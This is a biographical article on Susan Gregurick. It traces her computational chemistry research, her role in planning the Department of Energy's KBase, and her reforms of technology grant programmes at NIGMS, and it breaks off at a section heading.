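# Susan Gregurick: from computational chemistry to data science at the National Institutes of Health

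## Training and university research in computational chemistry, to 2007

Susan K. Gregurick is an American computational chemist who became a federal science administrator. Since September 2019 she has been Associate Director for Data Science at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and director of its Office of Data Science Strategy. Before that she was a university professor in Maryland, a programme manager at the Department of Energy and a division director at an NIH institute.

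Computational chemistry uses computer calculations to predict the structure, energy and motion of molecules. Most of it starts from the idea that every arrangement of a molecule's atoms has an energy, and that the molecule spends most of its time in or near low-energy arrangements. Chemists often picture these energies as a landscape, in which the valley floors are the stable shapes and the steepness of the valley walls determines how fast the atoms vibrate.

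Chemists calculate the energies in two main ways. They can solve the quantum-mechanical equations for the electrons approximately, which is accurate but slow, or they can use a force field, a set of formulas and fitted numbers that gives a molecule's energy for any arrangement of its atoms. A force field of the Amber type, the kind Gregurick worked with for years, has a spring-like term K(r − r₀)² for each bond, where r is the bond's length and r₀ its resting length. It has a similar term for each angle between bonds and a periodic term for twisting about a bond. For atoms further apart, it adds terms for the pull or push of their electric charges, a weak attraction, and a steep repulsion at close range. A computer can evaluate these terms very quickly, but the accuracy of the result depends on the fitted numbers.

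### Education and fellowships

Gregurick earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry and mathematics from the University of Michigan in 1987. She received her doctorate from the University of Maryland, College Park, in spring 1995, under the theoretical chemist Millard Alexander. Her dissertation dealt with open-shell systems, in which the outer electrons only partly fill their orbitals. Its two halves covered nitric oxide molecules bouncing off a silver surface and a loosely bound pair of argon and boron hydride. In a 2026 University of Maryland profile, *Leading Data Science Initiatives, People and Health Research into the Future*, she credits Alexander with teaching her that "science isn't done alone" and recalls long discussions with him about how theory, computation and experiment interact.

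Sources differ on the next five years. According to the same profile, she began her career after the doctorate by teaching computational chemistry at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). But NIH's *Selection of Dr. Susan Gregurick* (2019), the statement announcing her present appointment, gives 2000 to 2007 as the dates of her UMBC professorship. The NIH dates fit the other evidence better because they leave time for the two postdoctoral fellowships listed in Bio-IT World's *Susan Gregurick Previews Potential Elements of NIH's Next Strategic Plan*: a Lady Davis fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a Sloan fellowship at Maryland's Center for Advanced Research in Biotechnology in Shady Grove. Her papers with R. Benny Gerber, a chemist at the Hebrew University and the University of California, Irvine, began to appear in 1997. The profile probably omits the fellowships,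 though she may have done some teaching at UMBC before 2000.

Human Genome News' *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (2001) reports that the Sloan Foundation and the Department of Energy had jointly funded up to ten fellowships a year since 1995 to move physicists, mathematicians, chemists and computer scientists into computational molecular biology. Gregurick's Sloan fellowship was one of these. Her research also moved toward biology, from molecules of two or three atoms to peptides, sugars and DNA.

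### Finding the lowest-energy shape of a cluster

Her best-documented early paper is still small-molecule work. It concerns the shape that a handful of argon atoms take when they are cold enough to stick together in a cluster. A simple formula, the Lennard-Jones expression, gives the energy of each pair of atoms at distance r: 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], where ε sets the strength of the attraction and σ the size of the atom. The cluster's energy is the sum over all pairs, and the most stable shape is the one with the lowest total.

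The lowest-energy shape of a cluster is hard to find because there are so many local minima, shapes whose energy rises with any small movement of the atoms. A cluster of only 13 atoms has on the order of 1,000, and the number grows steeply as atoms are added. A search that only moves downhill in energy stops at the first minimum it reaches, and restarting it many times from random shapes helps less as the minima multiply. Simulated annealing, a popular remedy, imitates slow cooling from a high temperature so that the cluster can escape shallow minima early on, but it is guaranteed to find the lowest-energy shape only if the cooling is infinitely slow.

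A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidate shapes. In each generation, the program scores the candidates by energy, combines the coordinates of the better ones into new candidates and makes some random changes. Because a new candidate can look quite unlike its parents, the search can jump from one valley to another without crossing the ridge between them. But it also wastes a lot of computation. If a new candidate has two atoms almost on top of each other, the (σ/r)¹² term makes its energy enormous and the program discards it, even if moving the atoms slightly would have made it the best shape in the population.

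*Global Geometry Optimization of (Ar)n and B(Ar)n Clusters* (Gregurick, Alexander and Hartke, 1996) described a genetic algorithm that ran a rough downhill minimization on every candidate in every generation and included the slope of the energy in the scoring. In effect, the genetic part then had to choose only among local energy minima, whose number is very large but finite. For argon clusters of fewer than 30 atoms, the method reached the lowest energy far faster than either a conventional genetic algorithm or a random search.

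The three authors then added one boron atom to the argon atoms, which raised the same open-shell problem as the dissertation. Boron's outer electron can occupy any of three orbitals, so the energy comes from the lowest eigenvalue of a three-by-three matrix instead of a single formula. Boron attracts argon about as strongly as argon atoms attract each other in one orientation, but essentially repels it in the other. The boron atom nearly always replaced the argon atom with the fewest neighbours.

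Other chemists reworked the method within months. Niesse and Mayne (1996), in *Global geometry optimization of atomic clusters using a modified genetic algorithm*, kept the local descent, which they called an important innovation, but changed how the cluster was described. Gregurick's group had used the distances between atoms, coded as strings of ones and zeros. Niesse and Mayne used the atoms' x, y and z coordinates, stored as decimal numbers. A cluster of n atoms has n(n − 1)/2 distances but only 3n coordinates, so 29 atoms require 406 numbers in the old description and 87 in the new one. With this change and new rules for combining the coordinates, they reached clusters of 55 atoms, up from 29. They reported that computing time grew as n^3.3, compared with n^4.5 for the original, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the time by about 10 instead of about 23.

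That comparison somewhat overstates the revision's advantage. Both exponents describe the total time to build up to a given size, partly by "seeding", or starting each search from the best cluster one atom smaller. Niesse and Mayne seeded from five atoms upward and inferred that Gregurick's group had done so only above 20. Without seeding, over the range both groups covered (4 to 20 atoms), the exponents were 3.6 for the revision and 3.9 for the original, so doubling the number of atoms multiplied the computing time by about 12 and 15 respectively. The revised program was still faster at every size in that range, after a correction for the faster computer. Niesse and Mayne stopped each run once it matched the best energy in the literature, so at 38 atoms they missed a lower-energy structure that another group found that same year.

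### Vibrations and the faults of force fields

In Jerusalem, Gregurick turned to biological molecules and a way of checking their force fields, the formulas used to calculate their energy. Molecules absorb infrared light at the frequencies their atoms vibrate at, so chemists can test a force field by comparing the frequencies it predicts with a measured spectrum. The textbook calculation treats each vibration as an independent, perfect spring. Real bonds are "anharmonic", meaning they don't behave like perfect springs, and their vibrations affect each other, so the calculated frequencies can be far off. Chemists often multiply them by a correction factor, which improves the match but hides errors in the force field.

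The vibrational self-consistent field method deals with both effects. Joel Bowman had published it in the late 1970s, as had Gerber with Mark Ratner. A molecule with N vibrations has a single quantum equation in N variables, which can be solved directly only for the smallest molecules. The method assumes that the solution is a product of N functions, one for each vibration. Each vibration then has its own equation, in which it moves in the energy landscape averaged over the motion of all the others. Since those averages depend on the solutions, the program starts with a guess, solves the N equations, recomputes the averages and repeats these two steps until the energies stop changing. A later refinement adds a correction for what the averaging leaves out.

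In *Vibrational spectroscopy of peptides and peptide-water complexes* (1997), Gregurick, Fredj, Ron Elber and Gerber applied this approach to short chains of amino acids. They found that a single water molecule could attach to a two-unit serine peptide at several places, each with a distinct spectrum. The water shifted the peptide's own frequencies by up to 50 cm⁻¹, the usual unit of frequency in spectroscopy; the vibrations of such molecules run up to about 3,500 cm⁻¹. Replacing the standard formula for water with another also changed the spectrum significantly. For a peptide of three alanine units, the calculated frequencies agreed well with experiment for many of the stiffer vibrations. The researchers took the remaining discrepancies as a sign that the force field needed revision, and recommended using high-resolution spectroscopy of cold molecules in gas jets to revise it.

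Two years later, in *Anharmonic vibrational self-consistent field calculations as an approach to improving force fields*, Gregurick, Liu and colleagues (1999) tried the repair on glucose. They adjusted the atomic charges and some of the twisting terms of an Amber-type force field until the calculated spectrum of α-glucose matched the measured one to within 3.3 cm⁻¹. The adjusted force field also matched the spectrum of β-glucose to within 5.1 cm⁻¹, although that spectrum had not been used in the fit. The two forms of glucose differ only in the orientation of one group.

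As a harder test, the authors simulated both forms moving in water and computed the difference in free energy between them, which should be −0.3 kilocalories per mole. Three of six simulations gave that value, two gave +0.2, which has the wrong sign, and one gave roughly zero. The force field reproduced the molecule's spectrum almost perfectly but described the molecule poorly in moving water, so the authors concluded that it suited spectroscopy but not yet simulations of motion.

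In *Ab Initio and Improved Empirical Potentials*, a study from her first years at UMBC, Gregurick worked with Chaban and Gerber to calculate the 30 vibrations of N-methylacetamide, a 12-atom molecule that contains the same chemical link as the backbone of a protein. They used a standard force field, a force field they had refitted to the molecule's spectrum, and energies calculated directly from the quantum equations for the electrons. The quantum calculation required the energy at 28,080 geometries and took about four months on a workstation. Most of its frequencies fell within 30 cm⁻¹ of experiment, while the refitted force field was off by as much as 80 cm⁻¹.

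The authors also calculated how strongly each pair of vibrations is coupled, because the coupling governs how energy flows from one part of a molecule to another. The force field disagreed with the quantum calculation far more on these couplings than on the frequencies. For one of the characteristic vibrations of the protein link, it showed strong coupling to several other vibrations where the quantum calculation showed little. A simulation built on the force field could therefore send energy along paths that do not exist, even after the fit to the spectrum.

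The results of the refitting programme therefore suggested that refitting was largely unnecessary, at least for small molecules. Gerber, Brauer and colleagues, including Gregurick and Chaban, reached the same conclusion in a 2002 paper, *Calculation of anharmonic vibrational spectroscopy of small biological molecules*, using several test cases and two common force fields, AMBER and OPLS. Quantum calculations were then feasible for molecules of up to 15 or 20 atoms. Proteins and DNA have thousands of atoms, so they required a less computationally demanding description.

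### Predicting how DNA scatters neutrons

At UMBC Gregurick worked on large molecules with Susan Krueger of the neutron research centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in nearby Gaithersburg. In small-angle neutron scattering, a beam of neutrons passes through a solution and a detector counts the neutrons that come out at each of a range of small angles. The pattern gives information about the overall size and shape of the dissolved molecules, though not about individual atoms. The method allows molecules to be studied in salt water instead of in a crystal.

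Earlier analyses of DNA had mostly treated it as a rod. In 2005 Zhou, Krueger and Gregurick, in *A coarse graining approach to determine nucleic acid structures*, offered something between a rod and a full atomic model. (A note in the paper names Krueger and Gregurick as joint first authors.) Coarse-graining means replacing groups of atoms with simpler shapes so that a large molecule can be calculated quickly. The procedure starts from a structure already known from crystallography or simulation:

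1. Each phosphate group becomes a small sphere, and each base with its sugar becomes a flattened cylinder, in the position and orientation of the real atoms.
2. The program fills the shapes with random points, 150 for a base and 50 for a phosphate, and gives each point the neutron-scattering strength of its base. The sequence thus affects the result.
3. It measures the distances between all pairs of points and builds a weighted histogram of them, P(r).
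4. It converts the histogram into a predicted intensity, I(Q) ∝ ∫ P(r) [sin(Qr)/(Qr)] dr, where Q increases with the scattering angle.
5. It compares prediction and measurement by chi-squared, in this case the average squared gap between the two curves.

The test molecule was a double helix of ten base pairs, CCAACGTTGG, chosen as a check on the new method because chemists already expected it to take the ordinary B form of DNA at a salt concentration of 0.3 M (moles per litre). The B form fit the data best, with a chi-squared of 0.38, compared with 0.91 for Z, a left-handed helix, and 1.06 for A, a shorter and wider one. In a more concentrated DNA sample with 0.1 M salt, B again fit best at 0.58, followed by A (1.71) and Z (1.93). The calculation gave every data point equal weight regardless of its measurement error, so the chi-squared values can identify B as the best fit to the same data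 but are not meaningful on their own.

At higher salt concentrations, none of the three forms fitted the data. The average radius of the scattering objects rose from about 12 ångströms in the weakest solution to 15 at 1.0 M, and the researchers suspected that strands were assembling in groups of four. A four-stranded model, borrowed from the crystal structure of a different sequence, matched the shape of the 1.0 M curve with a chi-squared of 0.54. But four-stranded assemblies weigh twice as much as the double helix, so a solution containing only these assemblies would have doubled the intensity at the smallest angles. The measured intensity rose from 0.022 to only 0.024 at 0.5 M and 0.027 at 1.0 M, each with an uncertainty of 0.001. A mixture of 85% double helix and 15% four-stranded DNA fitted the 0.5 M data reasonably well. A 70:30 mixture did not fit at 1.0 M, where the data suggested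 still larger assemblies. The evidence for some kind of aggregation is good, but the exact proportions are based on a very small change in intensity.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation, that the user must already have a detailed structure. Their curve fitted better over most of the range than one from CRYSON, a widely used program designed for proteins, but they had run CRYSON on its default settings and conceded that these might not suit DNA.

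For molecules without a known structure, the group had a cruder program, LORES, which adjusts simple shapes such as cylinders and helices until they fit the data. *Conformational Changes in Single-Strand DNA as a Function of Temperature by SANS* (Zhou, Gregurick and colleagues, 2006) describes its use on a single ten-base strand heated from 25 to 80 °C. The strand's average radius grew from about 9 to 24 ångströms and returned to its original size on cooling. Measurements of heat and of ultraviolet absorption both put the midpoint of the change near 47 °C. The group proposed that the bases lie stacked like coins when cool and unstack when heated. Helix, cylinder and random coil models all gave similar radii, so the scattering data alone could not determine the strand's shape. The result mattered because chemists commonly judge the stability of double-stranded DNA at room temperature from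 its behaviour at its melting point, and that extrapolation goes wrong if the separated strands change between those temperatures.

It is hard to show that anyone built directly on the scattering programs. Krueger went on to work on a larger set of tools for the same purpose, which *SASSIE*, by Krueger and Curtis, describes as a suite for planning scattering experiments on biological molecules and analysing the data. *Atomistic Modelling of Scattering Data in the Collaborative Computational Project*, by Perkins, Wright and colleagues, lists among its authors Krueger and a Hailiang Zhang, which is also the name of a programmer Gregurick thanked in the 2005 paper. This suggests that some of the same people kept working toward the same purpose, but it doesn't prove that the code survived. The clearest case of later use of her university research is the local descent of 1996, which Niesse and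 Mayne carried over into their own program. Gregurick left UMBC for the Department of Energy in 2007.

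## Building a shared biology database at the Department of Energy, 2007–2013

The US Department of Energy funds biology because microbes and plants can help it make fuel from plant matter, store carbon in soil and clean up contaminated land. It does this through its Office of Biological and Environmental Research (BER), a part of the Office of Science that had a research budget of about $600 million a year in the early 2010s. Gregurick was a programme manager at BER. Her best-documented work there was planning the Systems Biology Knowledgebase, or KBase, a shared computing system for scientists who study microbes, plants and their communities.

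### What a programme manager decides

Programme managers at BER organize workshops to find out what a field needs, write calls for proposals, screen out ideas that have little to do with the department's missions, recruit outside scientists to judge the rest, and recommend which to fund. They then follow the projects through reports, reviews and site visits. The laboratories and universities hire the staff and do the research.

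Managers still have considerable power over a project. The BERAC Committee of Visitors' *Report to the Biological and Environmental Advisory Committee (BERAC)* (2014) describes how they use it. The committee's 16 scientists, most of them academics, checked how BER's biology division chose and supervised its projects. In one case, when the teams in a national laboratory project were failing to work together, BER's staff brought the three-year review forward by a year and held a site visit. They then stopped funding one part of the project but kept paying for its core research in full. The committee considered this fully appropriate. It was more worried about the division's resources. Nine managers ran the entire portfolio with two support staff and a visiting fellow, and the manager responsible for the Joint Genome Institute, BER's large DNA-sequencing centre, could make essentially one trip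 a year.

### Data in hundreds of laboratories

Systems biology is the study, usually with computer models, of how the parts of a cell or a community of organisms work together. It requires many kinds of data on the same organism, such as its genome, which genes are active, which proteins it makes and how fast it consumes nutrients. By 2009 one run of a sequencing machine produced 30 to 40 gigabytes, and even small centres could generate large datasets. Laboratories often kept the results on their own computers and built their own software to analyse them.

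The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Systems Biology Knowledgebase Implementation Plan* (2010) reported that databases differed in quality, that outsiders found many of them hard to use, and that nobody could search them all together. Even good collections of data on metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep a cell alive, used conflicting and sometimes undocumented formats. Hundreds of laboratories were duplicating one another's work on storage and software.

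Putting all the files in one place would not have solved this. BER's scientists studied organisms from hot springs, cow stomachs, the guts of wood-eating insects and deep underground, and a microbe's behavior depends on the conditions immediately around it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Why create a Systems Biology Knowledgebase?* explains that average conditions over a larger area are not enough, so each environmental dataset needs a description of where and how it was collected. Without one, a scientist can't tell whether two samples differ because of the organisms or their surroundings.

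BER's answer was a knowledgebase, a shared computing system that holds data, models, standards and analysis tools for one field. BER hoped that biologists would eventually be able to change something in a simulated cell, see the predicted effect, and decide which experiment was worth doing.

### Planning, 2008 to 2010

BER held a first workshop on the idea in May 2008 and published the report in March 2009. The detailed design came from a year-long project of workshops and five small pilot studies, which the department funded through the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 economic stimulus law.

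The pilots tested technologies that KBase might use, and the U.S. Department of Energy reported mixed results. One team tried a new type of database, spread over many computers, on a large collection of microbial genomes. The database had long-term potential but wasn't ready for large-scale use. Another team found that comparing DNA sequences from mixed microbial communities was a good candidate for splitting among many computers. A third built a prototype that suggested how to engineer an organism to turn a given raw material into a desired chemical, using genes from other species if necessary.

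Five workshops ran from November 2009 to June 2010. The first, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, dealt with cloud computing, in which users draw on remote computers as they need them. About 100 plant scientists, breeders and data specialists attended the second, held in San Diego jointly with the Department of Agriculture. A February workshop near Washington covered microbes, and a March workshop in California covered microbial communities. At the last workshop, in June, 80 participants had to narrow down more than ten scientific goals. They agreed that strong success in a few areas would be better than a little progress in many, and chose six goals, two each for microbes, plants and microbial communities, based on likely impact and feasibility within a few years.

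About 300 people contributed to the workshops and to the plan, which BER issued on 30 September 2010. The plan lists Gregurick as the department's contact. She and Bob Cottingham of Oak Ridge National Laboratory were the only people to co-organize all five workshops. But in the acknowledgements, BER credited Cottingham and his Oak Ridge colleague Brian Davison with the "vision and leadership" behind the effort, and an information group at Oak Ridge put the text into its final form. A government office is more likely to thank its contractors than its own staff, so the acknowledgements may understate her share. The evidence shows that she helped organize the planning as a government official, but not that she designed the system.

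### From a scientific goal to a computing task

For each of the six goals, biologists first stated a scientific objective. They then wrote out a workflow, the computing equivalent of a laboratory protocol, listing the data, steps and tools needed to meet the objective. Computer scientists used the workflow to determine what the system had to do, and the two groups divided this into tasks with staff and deadlines. This process was meant to keep programmers from building technology that biologists had no use for.

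One of the two objectives for microbes was to reconstruct a microbe's metabolic network, the full set of chemical reactions its cells can carry out, and use it to predict how the microbe grows. Engineers who want a bacterium to make fuel need to know which reactions to add, remove or speed up. The workflow went roughly as follows:

1. Software assigns a likely function to each gene in the genome and infers which reactions the resulting enzymes carry out. This gives a draft network.
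2. A program lists the gaps, such as a missing enzyme, and the inconsistencies, such as a compound with no connection to the rest of the network.
3. Other tools propose ways to fill the gaps and reject weak guesses about genes that don't fit the rest of the network.
4. Biologists test the proposals in experiments.
5. The results go back into the database and correct the network.

Flux balance analysis is a common way to predict growth from such a network. Modellers write the network as a table S, with a row for each compound and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of that compound the reaction makes, or uses up if the number is negative. In steady growth no compound inside the cell piles up or runs out, so the list of reaction rates, v, has to satisfy Sv = 0. The available nutrients limit some of the rates. The computer then finds the rates that produce new cell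 material fastest within these limits. If the fastest possible production is zero, the model predicts that the microbe will not grow. One enzyme missing from the network can make this prediction wrong, which is why the workflow involves so much searching for gaps.

The planners estimated that KBase would need terabytes of storage and more than 1,000 processor cores for this objective. The tasks included collecting growth measurements for important organisms (months 1 to 36), converting existing models to a common file format (months 1 to 12) and building about 20 hand-checked networks as a standard for judging the automatic ones (months 12 to 60).

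The U.S. Department of Energy also set accuracy targets for growth predictions. They were to be 85% accurate by the second year and, by the fourth, 90% accurate for hand-checked models and 70% for automatic ones. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested nutrients support growth, because if a microbe grows on 80% of them, a program that always predicts growth is right 80% of the time.

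Predicting whether a strain grows at all was the first of five tests, and probably the easiest. The second compared predicted reaction rates with rates measured using carbon isotopes. The third added the amount of each compound in the cell, and the fourth added the effects of small changes in enzyme levels. In the fifth, a model had to predict how the cell would change over time after a large shock, such as a change in its oxygen supply.

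### Open data and the problem of buy-in

The plan for KBase let anyone use its data and methods, and copy and modify its software. Outsiders could also contribute code, which a group of experts would review much as a journal reviews a paper. But scientists build careers on being first to publish, so the planners allowed them to keep data and programs in private accounts until publication. They left the details of these embargoes to a later policy, to be based on BER's existing data-release rules.

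The plan also proposed a governance board of researchers, tool builders and data producers, which would recommend policies and review progress. The project's managers and the department's programme officers would give final approval. The planners listed a lack of authority as one of the board's risks, and proposed that the department address it by providing incentives "through funding and other mechanisms".

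Many of those involved thought winning over other scientists, or "buy-in", was as important as solving the technical problems. Biologists who spend weeks describing data for strangers get little in return, and programmers who maintain other people's software publish few papers. The planners suggested reputation scores for tools and datasets, and rewards that would fit with publication, funding and tenure. The same problem came up when Gregurick later worked on data sharing at NIH.

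The participants disagreed about technical standards. Some had seen committees spend years on lists of required information that grew to include everything anyone might want. They agreed that KBase needed common formats for exchanging files. Beyond that, the planners doubted that standards needed a major effort in the first year or two, and expected people to settle many of them as they did the work.

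### The award and the outside review

In late 2010 BER funded 11 university-led projects to develop methods that KBase could use, including a simulator of microbial colony growth and a vocabulary for describing energy-related genes. It funded KBase itself in 2011. Berkeley Lab leads the collaboration, with Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge national laboratories and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, according to its article *KBase Flagship Paper Published in Nature Biotechnology* (2018). Adam Arkin of Berkeley Lab is the lead investigator, and Cottingham and Argonne's Christopher Henry are his co-leads. Arkin had co-chaired the February 2010 workshop, so two of the three leaders had helped plan the system.

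That overlap makes the fairness of the competition more important. BER invited letters of intent from the national laboratories, asked a few groups for full proposals, obtained written reviews and called the applicants in to defend their plans. The BERAC Committee of Visitors recommended this process as a model. But BER then merged a poorly reviewed proposal with a well-reviewed one, which is how four national laboratories came to be involved. The committee couldn't tell from the files when or why this had happened. It thought programme management had probably made the decision, accepted that such flexibility was useful, and asked for better records.

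BER replied in October 2014 in the U.S. Department of Energy's *BER Response to the Report of the BERAC Committee of Visitors* (2014). It traced KBase to the 2008 workshop, pointed to the general guidelines it had already given the committee, and promised to explain its procedures more clearly in future, but it did not explain the merger. Gregurick had been the department's contact for the plan a year before the award, so she may well have taken part in the decision, but the available records don't show who made it.

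BER gave fuller answers to the practical criticisms. The committee wanted BER to reconsider the balance between plants and microbes, and BER cited a new agreement to coordinate with a plant-data project at the National Science Foundation. The committee also asked for computing capacity to match future demand. BER replied that KBase already ran on linked systems at four national laboratories and was preparing for wider use. The committee raised possible duplication between KBase and the Joint Genome Institute, as a 2011 committee had, and BER said it was committed to a "seamless" connection between the two.

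The committee also thought that KBase, as a new project, would benefit greatly from more direct contact with its programme manager. By then Gregurick had left for NIH, and the division was looking for a new computational biologist, quite possibly to fill her old post. The Committee of Visitors' *Report to the Biological and Environmental Research Advisory Committee (BERAC)* (2017) notes that the division had since hired a manager for computational bioscience, but that the travel budget was still too small.

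### What KBase became

KBase is now a free website where scientists upload data or choose from public collections, run analysis programs on them, and keep everything in a document called a Narrative. Colleagues can open a Narrative and repeat the analysis without writing code. When scientists publish a Narrative, KBase can automatically cite the people who supplied the data and tools, which partly solves the problem of credit that worried the planners in 2010.

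One group has used KBase to share more than 160 samples of river microbes, which many researchers collected across 90% of US watersheds. KBase's *2025 Performance Management Metrics End of Year Summary* (2025) also describes a new service that moves genomes directly from the Joint Genome Institute into a user's account. The service began as a trial in spring 2025, so the two organizations were still improving their connection more than a decade after BER's promise.

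By the end of March 2026 the system had 54,500 user accounts and 131,100 Narratives, and 928 publications had cited it since 2014, according to KBase's *Our first community contributions and collaborations of 2026* (2026). The number of accounts is a poor measure of regular use, since it would include someone who signed up for a single class. Publications are better evidence, and 152 new ones appeared in 2025. According to annual figures from Ellen Dow of the KBase team, only 138 of the 876 publications up to the end of that year, about 16%, were linked to projects funded by the Department of Energy. This fits the aim of opening the system to any laboratory, but it also means that most published work using KBase comes from outside the department's own research programme.

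It is harder to tell how open the data have become. In March 2026 KBase held 1,477 terabytes of user data and 24.7 terabytes of public data. The user data may include many duplicates and intermediate results, so the ratio doesn't show how much useful data scientists are keeping private. The planners had also proposed asking users what would happen to their research "if Kbase went away", and the answers would be a better measure of KBase's value than the number of accounts or terabytes.

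Scientists still use KBase to make the growth predictions described in the 2010 plan. They have run its newest tools for building metabolic models, released in 2024, more than 30,000 times. The team has also trained machine-learning programs on 819 microbial genomes and 242 carbon sources to predict which carbon sources a microbe can live on. The 2025 summary gives no accuracy figures for either, so it doesn't show whether KBase met the targets of 85% and 90%.

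The planners' optimism about standards has held up less well. In 2025 KBase's staff described combining different kinds of biological data at scale as one of the field's most pressing problems. They had found that even data meeting the widely used FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) often could not be combined without further work, and they were rebuilding the system's data model to address this.

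## Division director at NIGMS and appointment to the data science post, 2013–2019

NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres (Ginexi, 2026), most of which concentrate on a disease, an organ or a stage of life. Congress gives most of them their own budgets, and each institute's director decides how to spend the money with advice from a legally required council. A central Office of the Director sets policy for the whole agency and coordinates work that several institutes share. Gregurick ran a division of one institute, NIGMS, from 2013 to 2019. Since then she has worked in the Office of the Director, where she needs the cooperation of all the institutes and centres.

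Her institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), funds basic research on life processes. It also trains scientists and supports work in a few clinical areas that involve several organs, such as sepsis and wound healing (NIGMS, 2026). Shortly before Gregurick arrived, it had more than 4,500 research grants, about a tenth of NIH's total, according to Technology Networks' *Cell Biologist Chris A. Kaiser to Lead NIH's National Institute*.

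Gregurick joined NIGMS in 2013, when automatic federal spending cuts had reduced the institute's appropriation for the year by about 5%, to $2.29 billion. Judith Greenberg, the acting director, reported in posts now archived in NIGMS's *Judith Greenberg* that the institute would cut existing grants by 3.5% and expected to fund only 18% of the applications competing for research project grants.

### The division and its director's powers

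NIGMS had formed the division in 2012 by combining its work in computational biology with technology programmes from the National Center for Research Resources, a former NIH centre. The division was first called the Division of Biomedical Technology, Bioinformatics, and Computational Biology. It later added biophysics and became the Division of Biophysics, Biomedical Technology, and Computational Biosciences.

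When Greenberg announced Gregurick's appointment on 1 July 2013, the division was funding centres for biomedical technology and systems biology, along with computer models of how infectious diseases spread. It also worked with the National Science Foundation on mathematical biology. The division's size is unclear, but it was probably a good deal larger than its apparent forerunner, the Center for Bioinformatics and Computational Biology, because it also took on 34 technology centres. The forerunner had more than 250 grants worth about $92 million in 2007, according to NIGMS.

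A division director supervises the staff who manage grants in a group of fields, and proposes new grant programmes or changes to existing ones. Each proposal goes to the institute's advisory council as a short outline called a concept. If the council approves it, a call for applications and outside review follow, much as at the Department of Energy. The director therefore has most influence over the rules on what a grant pays for, how long it lasts and what reviewers should look for. Gregurick's best-documented work at NIGMS was a change to rules of this kind.

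### Centres with two jobs

The older technology centres, which NIGMS called Biomedical Technology Research Resources, invented research tools and gave other scientists access to them. In 2012 there were 65 in the country, 34 at NIGMS and 31 at the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering. NIGMS's *Biomedical Technology Resources for the Research Community* (2012) credits the programme, then 50 years old, with bringing computers into the laboratory and helping to turn magnetic resonance into a medical imaging method.

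A centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for example, develops ways to work out the structure of molecules by firing electrons at extremely small crystals. It trains visiting scientists in the method and lets them use it. Such centres also take on "driving biomedical projects", in which outside researchers with their own funding bring problems hard enough to advance the technology.

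Tying a tool's development to a biomedical question works well when the tool is nearly ready and needs demanding users, but less well early or late in the tool's life. In 2016, NIGMS staff argued in posts collected in *Concept Clearances* that the requirement could hinder good ideas for early inventions, because inventors had to produce biological results before their instrument worked.

Mature tools had a different problem, which NIGMS (2019) described in a later call for applications. Users of a mature facility want reliable service at a reasonable cost, while reviewers of research grants look for new research. Judging a service like a research project could create "perverse incentives". For instance, a facility might promise inventions its users didn't need to get its grant renewed.

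### One type of grant for each stage

NIGMS separated the stages over about four years, beginning with the most mature technology, synchrotrons. These particle accelerators produce intense X-rays, which biologists use to find the structures of proteins. NIGMS had been paying for its share of these facilities through various grants. In September 2015 Gregurick and three colleagues announced a single replacement for these grants, worth $1–3 million a year in direct costs (which exclude the host institution's overheads). Reviewers would judge the facilities mainly on how well they served their users.

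Two types of grant for the earliest stage followed in late 2016. One paid for two years of high-risk work for which the applicant had no preliminary data. The other paid for developing an emerging technology and could be renewed only once. Neither allowed a significant biomedical study. In September 2018, Gregurick obtained the council's approval to continue both and add an option for faster three-year projects on limited budgets, according to NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 13-14, 2018* (2018).

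An outside panel evaluated the technology centres in December 2015 and recommended more flexibility, a wider range of technologies and more turnover. The following September, Gregurick (2016) presented a revised programme to the council in *Biomedical Technology Research Resources Concept Clearance*. She proposed four to six awards a year, with $800,000 a year in direct costs for a new centre and $10 million set aside for the first year. Centres could bring in outside inventors for short collaborations, and one panel would compare all the applications.

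The change with the largest consequences was a time limit. Gregurick (2016), in *Revised Biomedical Technology Research Resources Program*, told scientists that most centres should not expect renewal beyond three five-year cycles, and that each would need a plan for keeping its tools available afterwards. Some of those tools could become commercial products or free software. Others would still need public money, and in June 2019 NIGMS created National and Regional Resources grants for them. The full sequence then looked like this (the codes are NIH's labels for types of grant):

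| State of the technology | Grant | What the grant pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Untested idea | Exploratory grant (R21) | Two years of high-risk development |
| Emerging technology | Focused grant (R01) | Development without a major biomedical study |
| Working technology that needs refining | Technology centre (P41, later RM1) | Refinement with demanding users, generally for up to 15 years |
| Mature technology | Synchrotron grant (P30) or National and Regional Resources grant (R24) | Access, training and upkeep, with renewal possible |

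### How the resource grants worked

A National and Regional Resource could be a laboratory facility, a collection of research materials or a software package. It had to serve many scientists across several states or the whole country, whatever disease or organism they studied. NIGMS compared the intended scale to that of a synchrotron beamline. It gave a more modest guide in a later version of the call, which was typically more than 100 investigators.

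NIGMS expected the average award to be $750,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years. The leader had to spend at least 20% of full-time effort on the resource, and a senior scientist had to spend more than half. Applicants described five representative user projects and listed the publications the resource had made possible over the previous five years. Awards could be renewed with no fixed limit, as long as many scientists needed the resource and nobody else, such as a commercial supplier, could provide the service cost-efficiently.

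The grants did not cover major technology development, although NIGMS acknowledged that the line between an upgrade and an invention was not always clear. A centre for nuclear magnetic resonance, for example, could use its grant to buy a new probe from a manufacturer but not to develop a prototype. The line is probably harder to draw for software, which needs frequent rewriting just to run on new computers. NIGMS allowed resources to improve their code and move it to the cloud.

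One of the centres that made the move had spent three decades at the University of Illinois developing VMD, a program for displaying molecules, and NAMD, which simulates their motion. *Resource for Macromolecular Modeling and Visualization*, NIH's 2022 grant record, lists a resource grant of about $1.2 million for that year and more than 125,000 users. A centre that old could not have continued for long under the 15-year rule, so the new grants provided another way to fund widely used software.

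### Reactions and credit

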